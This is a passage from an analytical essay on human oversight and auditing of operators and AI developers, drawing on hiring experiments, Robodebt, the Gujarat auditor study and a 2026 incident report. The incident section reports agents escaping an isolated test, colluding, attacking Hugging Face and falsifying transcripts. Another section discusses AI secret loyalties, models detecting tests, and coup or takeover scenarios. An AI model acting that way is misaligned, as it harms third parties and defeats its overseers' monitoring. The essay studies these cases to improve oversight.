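About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told users which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

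The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, but they didn't follow either of them much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment. A coin toss would have managed 50. The average results show what this cost them:

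| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: points repaid by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Human resources: sums done by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Human resources: sums done by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The AI's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants. The 55 percent figure also won't apply to every workplace. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* gives a far higher rate in its headline, from a different experiment.

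The discrimination was modest. Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise equal man about 54 percent of the time. The regression results imply that Germans chose an Italian over an otherwise equal German about 44 percent of the time, while Italians had almost no preference. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the Germans' preference for Germans. The generic AI made people less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender is less clear, because Gaudeul and colleagues say in their summary that it introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis that it reduced an existing bias against men.

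The professionals treated fair and unfair advice alike, but this doesn't show that they didn't care about fairness. Participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. Many may not have taken in the explanation, or may have distrusted any AI. A manager who sees an operator treat fair and unfair advice alike can't tell from that alone whether the operator is bigoted, distrusts AI or skipped the instructions.

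Asking people about their own behavior didn't help either. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people had little insight into their decisions and may also have given answers that made them look good. An employer who asks operators whether they put safety first is likely to face the same problem, and operators have more at stake than study volunteers.

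The EDPS reports this experiment together with evidence that professionals put their company ahead of fairness. That evidence comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers and some small workshops. The participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and, according to Gaudeul and colleagues, expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The experiment itself had no employer whose wishes could conflict with fairness. The interviews give a believable account of how obedience feels, but 13 people are too few to show how common it is.

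### What Robodebt's staff knew

According to the EDPS, staff on Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, had the power and understanding to override the system, but volume targets turned their intentions away from protecting claimants.

Some evidence supports the part about targets. A former compliance officer who worked on the rollout in 2015 told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that managers were obsessed with performance indicators and that staff who raised concerns were effectively told to keep quiet. However, none of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mentions staff targets. Two deal directly with whether managers listen. The first is for "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when the agency designs new programmes, and the second is for better ways for staff to give feedback, with managers who review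 it and respond.

Those recommendations fit what many staff said about themselves. Johnson (2023) reports on anonymous submissions in which frontline workers said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The Canberra Times describes public servants who told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that one official expressed reservations about the lack of testing as early as 2014, and that others who felt silenced left the public service.

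At least some operators seem to have had good intentions and no effective way to act on them, although the witnesses who came forward may not be typical, and people have reasons to say afterwards that they had doubts. The EDPS's description of misaligned motives is therefore too simple. A worker who wanted to hit a target, one who feared for their job and one who had complained twice and given up could all have sent the same notice. The scheme also changed over time, so one description of what staff did may not fit every stage. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, beginning with a manual programme followed by online versions, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*.

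Checks on the loyalty of frontline staff would not have found the failures of senior officials in the robodebt scheme. *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that the commission found 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. Two of them were former heads of the department that ran the scheme. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024) adds that the inquiry blamed intimidating senior leaders for a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. Some of those leaders had given junior staff unsustainable workloads, then used the workload to explain why the department had paid too little attention to legal and ethical risks.

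### What vetting can find

Vetting works best on facts an employer can confirm, such as an applicant's identity, past jobs and any fraud convictions. These checks are worth doing for anyone who can switch off a filter or approve access to sensitive files. But they can't show what a person will want next year, and someone with a clean record may be planning a first offence.

Some employers also use polygraphs to test for deception. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for unusual reactions. An honest person who fears a false accusation may react strongly too.

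Even a fairly accurate test runs into trouble when very few people are disloyal. Suppose an organisation tests 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and the test flags 80 percent of spies and 10 percent of everyone else (all invented figures). It flags four spies and about 500 innocent people, and one spy passes. Bayes' rule gives the general result. If b is the share of employees who are disloyal, s the share of disloyal employees whom the test flags, and f the share of loyal employees whom it flags, then

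P(disloyal | flagged) = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and a test flags 80 percent of spies and 10 percent of loyal employees, the chance that a flagged employee is a spy is about 0.8 percent. To raise that chance to 50 percent while still flagging 80 percent of spies, the test could flag only one loyal employee in 1,250. The organisation could require a stronger reaction before it flagged anyone. In a workforce of 5,000 with five spies, if the test then flagged 1 percent of loyal employees and 40 percent of spies, it would flag about 50 innocent people and miss three of the spies.

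A pass also gives only limited reassurance. Under the original figures, it lowers the chance that someone is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,500, and only if the spies haven't practised. If managers relax other controls because everyone has passed, the organisation could be less safe than before.

A second test could narrow the list. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave about three spies and 50 innocent people. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who sweats with anxiety at the first interview is likely to do so at the second, when they know they are under suspicion.

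Loyal employees bear most of the burden of these investigations. If each investigation took 20 hours, investigating 500 loyal employees would take about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's working time. Those employees might lose access to their work while they waited, and some colleagues would remember the suspicion long after the investigator had dropped it. The burden can also fall unevenly. For example, a rule that treats relatives abroad as a warning sign will flag immigrants more often, however loyal they are.

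An employer that uses such a test should therefore never dismiss or demote anyone because of a flag alone. It should tell people what raised the concern wherever it safely can, hear their explanation, and keep their pay and position unchanged in the meantime. For most operators, including the one at the software company, the numbers are a good reason not to mass test for deception at all.

Vetting before hiring misses whatever changes later. Personnel reliability programmes try to catch these changes by checking people repeatedly. The US military runs one for staff who work with nuclear weapons. It screens people before they start, then relies on supervisors, medical staff and colleagues to notice changes such as drug use or serious emotional strain. It can remove someone from sensitive duties, sometimes only temporarily. Repeated checks are better than a single interview for detecting coercion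 and personal crises, because the signs may appear years into the job.

Employers can't easily measure how much harm these programmes prevent. An employer can count the people it removes, but it can't tell how many of them would have done anything wrong. Sabotage is so rare that years could pass without an incident even if there were no programme. The employer can, however, check whether people follow the programme's steps, for example by finding out whether supervisors reported changes they are known to have noticed. The programme can also discourage the honesty it depends on. An operator who expects to lose their post for seeing a psychiatrist has a strong reason not to see one, so temporary removal should be routine, confidential and without loss of pay.

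### Limits that work whatever the motive

Even without knowing an operator's motives, an employer can limit the harm the operator could do. The software company could keep every deleted table for 30 days and let only someone outside the monitoring team permanently erase them. If an operator then approved the deletion of the customer table, it might cause an outage, but the records would survive. The company could also let each operator approve actions only for the systems they normally review. These limits protect against mistakes as well as malice, so they are easier to justify to staff than a loyalty test.

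Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of it. The operator who approves actions should not also be able to change the threshold, edit the log or choose which decisions an auditor sees. Otherwise, an operator who wanted to let a harmful command run could raise the threshold so that the tool never flagged it, and would never have to explain an approval. Two-person authorisation applies the same idea to a single action. Separation also makes coercion less attractive, since a criminal gains little by threatening someone who can't complete the task alone.

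Dividing authority between two people takes time, and a team of three may be too small to divide the work properly. In an emergency, there may also be no time to find the second person. The company can let one person act alone in an emergency, provided that the permission expires quickly and someone else examines every use.

Pay is easier to change. Suppose the company paid 50 cents for each alert an operator closed, and there were always more waiting. An operator who spent two minutes and 24 seconds on each would earn $12.50 an hour, while one who spent 30 seconds would earn $60, so reading the commands properly would cost an operator $47.50 an hour. A bonus for each blocked action would instead reward operators for blocking harmless ones. A fixed wage avoids both problems, but the company should also look at how it rewards managers, because a manager with a bonus for short queues can press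 operators to hurry without changing their wages.

None of this helps an operator who sees the harm but is afraid to stop it. The software company could give its operators a written right to block an action without a manager's permission, and a way to report pressure to someone other than that manager. A year later, the company could compare the shifts, ratings and promotions of operators who had used these rights with those of their colleagues. With only a few such operators the comparison would prove little, but a pattern of lost shifts would be reason to suspect retaliation.

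Operators who are free to override an AI can also act on their own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people set aside the fair AI's advice partly to suit their own preferences among applicants, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Giving this feedback doesn't require assuming a bad motive, and it allows operators who have been treating one group differently without noticing to correct it.

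### Insiders at AI developers

At a company that develops advanced AI, the leaders may have the most power to misuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Its summary names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. The paper concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

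Even dictators now depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did this work and obeyed only the leader would remove that obstacle. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to operators. If a developer's staff might refuse to switch off a filter, replacing them with an AI that follows every instruction from the chief executive would remove that safeguard.

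Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve everyone but really serves one person. Like a disloyal operator, such a system could behave perfectly until the moment that mattered. A developer can test copies of an AI in thousands of invented situations, which it can't do with an employee, but the system might still be able to tell a real opportunity from a test.

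The third danger Davidson and colleagues describe is that a few officials could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They propose that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Most of these measures don't require anyone to judge a leader's character, which is sensible because employees are badly placed to vet their own chief executive.

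Wider access makes it harder for one group to keep a capability to itself, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse or leak it. A developer could limit this risk by letting outsiders use and inspect a system under supervision without giving them its weights. The broader argument is a forecast, and nobody has data on how often such attempts would happen or succeed. It is still a good reason to include senior staff in any rule about who can turn off monitoring.

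In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to seize power, because the person would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, operators who can refuse and report protect against disloyal AI as well as disloyal leaders.

The law protects some of these operators when they report concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic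 risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees, to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

Both laws leave out much of what an operator might notice first. Suppose an executive asks an operator to exempt one account from monitoring and gives no reason. The request might be the start of something serious without breaking any law or posing a catastrophic danger that anyone could yet identify. An engineer in another department who heard about it might fall outside California's special protection and have to rely on general employment law. Even with a legal right to compensation, someone who loses a job may wait years to receive it. The Robodebt workers who described illegal debt recovery to a Royal Commission still asked it not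 to reveal their names.

A developer can fill part of this gap by promising employees and contractors, in their contracts, that it won't punish honest reports about safety or monitoring, even if the reported conduct was legal. The developer should also protect the person accused. The executive may have had a good reason for the exemption, such as a confidential legal matter, or the operator may have misunderstood the request. An investigator from outside the executive's chain of command should hear both sides, and the account should stay under monitoring until the investigation ends.

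## Outside audits of operators and their employers

An investigator from another department still works for the same company. The company sets its operators' workload, chooses the figures managers judge them by, keeps the logs and decides which failures outsiders hear about. Anyone who examined only the operators could easily blame them for conditions they didn't choose. For example, an outsider who timed Cigna's doctors but never saw their monthly speed scorecards would have missed much of the explanation for how fast they worked.

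An employer can also mislead people without falsifying anything. Suppose the software company's operator catches 70 percent of planted harmful commands on average, and the company runs a test of 20 such commands every month. A single test has less than a 4 percent chance of showing a hit rate of 90 percent or more. Over a year, there is about a 35 percent chance that at least one test will, and the company could publish that result and withhold the other eleven.

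### An audit at the software company

Suppose a large customer insists on an outside audit of the company's ten operators. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope in writing. It should include the operators' decisions, the tool's settings, staffing, targets, pay and every internal test from the past year. A clean report covers only what is in scope. If staffing were left out, the auditor could truthfully report that operators followed the procedure without checking whether anyone can follow it properly at 200 flags a day.

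The auditor needs the raw log, the saved screens and the record of settings, because a summary would contain only what the company chose to include. Hashes held outside the company can show whether anyone has altered the log. To check that the log is complete, the auditor can pick 100 deletions at random from the database's records and look for the matching decisions in the log. If all 100 are there, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than 3 percent of deletions are missing.

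The auditor should also choose which decisions to re-examine. A random sample from every operator and shift lets the auditor estimate how often operators are wrong. The auditor can add some suspicious cases, such as four-second approvals of large deletions, but should report them separately, since mixing them in would make the operators look worse than they are.

Interviews can bring out instructions that were never logged. The auditor should interview operators without a manager present and ask them all the same questions, including what happened the last time they blocked something a developer wanted. If people on different shifts separately describe the same pressure to hurry, that is good evidence about the employer. Operators' accounts of how carefully they work are weaker evidence, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little insight into their own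 decisions.

An auditor who sits beside an operator for a shift can see how the operator looks things up and who interrupts them. People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so the auditor should compare the visit with the log from earlier shifts. An operator who typically spent 20 seconds on a flag in the month before the visit, but 90 seconds during it, is able to do the job properly but usually doesn't, or is usually prevented from doing so.

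The auditor can also plant new harmful commands. An unannounced second round six months later shows whether the company's promised improvements worked or people were careful only while the auditor was around.

The auditor and the company should agree on the terms of publication before the audit starts. If the company could decide what to publish after reading the results, the public would mostly see favorable ones. The report should give the sample sizes and list what the auditor couldn't examine and what the company removed.

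### Auditors in Gujarat

If the software company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

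The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

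To test the honesty of audits under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of those plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but in the repeat readings 41 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

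Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new terms applied. This is strong evidence that the terms changed how firms reported, rather than attracting more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

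Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They argue that the changes support one another, because a high fixed fee does little if the plant can add a bribe, and repeat readings do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win their next client. They also compare the repeat readings to the planted violations in Rahman's theory, since both give an employer an independent answer to check against the monitor's.

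Two features of the Gujarat case would be hard to reproduce at the software company. First, a second team can measure a chimney again ten days later and expect a similar result, but nobody can later measure how attentive an operator was at 3:40 pm. Second, the regulator could punish plants. About one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report.

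### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

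The investigators read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

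Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious cases. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model deliberately deceived them.

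METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could state at the top whether anything important was missing. METR stated that, apart from cuts noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

The agreed questions were all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid anything, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They could therefore report almost nothing about the people who were supposed to supervise the 1,200 agents.

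### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the main public source of information about those people. The investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims.

According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

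OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to investigate, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert belongs with those it failed to act on, since the tool flagged the activity and people looked at it and partly understood it. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the agents' communication channel or its significance. Its responders had identified the channel on 27 June, so more than a week later the information still seems not to have reached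 those leaders. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, this is a failure to pass information from the real-time layer to the layer above it.

This isn't enough to conclude that the on-call staff were careless. OpenAI doesn't say what the alert showed them, how long they had, whether they could have stopped the test on their own authority, or what they expected to happen if they did. It plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause or end an activity, which suggests that the rules had been unclear. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a different weakness and somebody decided to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

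An outside auditor could have interviewed the on-call staff, read their messages from 27 June and asked who approved the restart. The NTSB investigated Uber's decisions in much the same way after the Tempe crash. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms for METR as far too restrictive. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, required by law if companies wouldn't grant them voluntarily.

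METR itself has proposed broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months and would also examine how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would still leave staff decisions largely unexamined unless someone added questions about them.

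### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation later that month.

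The Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026) that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls could include how staff handle alerts, but the reported terms don't require an auditor to check this. CNBC reported in "AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight" (2026) that it was still undecided who would fund the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to.

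Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, goes furthest. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the risks of misbehaving models. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the assessments, but it can require cuts in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

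The word "practices" is broad enough to include how people respond to alerts, so METR could investigate something like the 27 June decision if it happened at Anthropic. But one exception prevents the researchers from seeing material protected by lawyer–client confidentiality, and companies often involve lawyers when something goes badly wrong. OpenAI, for instance, describes outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them as key partners in its response to the July incident. If Anthropic's lawyers interviewed staff after an incident, METR might have to repeat the interviews.

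Anthropic's other evaluators work on different terms. Infobae reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

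OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company, whether strong tests can provoke this, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether its reasoning would be detectable. None of the four questions covers what a person does after a monitor detects something. However, Apollo will see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, which would be a good starting point for studying how people respond.

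Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A condition that matters more for checking operators is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge. But if a manager told an operator in person to approve flags faster, the operator's account might be the only evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

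Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whichever account is correct, an evaluator's right to interview staff is of little use if the staff think that answering could get them fired. Legal protection for whistleblowers won't reassure an employee who has noticed only that the night shift approves everything.

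These arrangements meet few of the conditions that accompanied honest reporting in Gujarat. The companies choose their evaluators, and no central fund pays the evaluators, although METR's policy of refusing payment removes part of the same problem. No second team is known to repeat a random share of an evaluator's work, and no regulator is prepared to act on the accord's audits as Gujarat's regulator acted on audits there. The strongest agreements improve on Gujarat's old system in one way, by letting the public read the auditor's findings and its complaints about what the company removed.

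### Secrecy, cost and friendly auditors

Companies have real reasons to keep some findings secret. Anthropic argues that details of its safety work could help people with bad intentions or reveal commercially sensitive facts about how it trains models. Its answer is to show evaluators a great deal and let them publish their conclusions with enough evidence to support them. This should work well for operator conduct, since a finding such as "reviewers dismissed a third of correct alerts" reveals nothing about a model's design. Operators also need privacy. In a team of ten, the auditor can publish the range of hit rates without names, but in a team of two, everyone at the company would know whose rate was lower.

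Audits of frontier developers are also expensive, and there may be too few people to do them. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people can't audit such a company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Another specialist replies that a model going rogue is itself a business risk, so oversight is part of staying in business. Both points are reasonable, and six people would achieve more if they sampled a few processes thoroughly than if they tried to read everything.

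Auditing operators should cost much less than auditing the models. At the software company, an auditor would need about 67 hours to re-examine 200 decisions at ten minutes each, interview ten operators for an hour each and observe three eight-hour shifts. That is less than two weeks' work for one person, not counting the time needed to write the planted commands and the report.

Capture is harder to prevent, because an auditor that takes no money may still want the company to invite it back. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders affected some of its judgement calls as it drafted the text and negotiated cuts. Limits on how long an auditor can serve won't solve the problem alone, because Gujarat's auditors invented readings despite such a limit.

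AI companies could pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would appoint evaluators at random and send a second team to repeat some of their work. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms to choose from each year. Far fewer organisations can assess an advanced AI model, and several companies already use the same ones, so choosing among them at random would change little at first. Many more people could check whether operators read their alerts, have enough time and can stop an action without asking a manager. Random appointment could therefore start with audits of operators.
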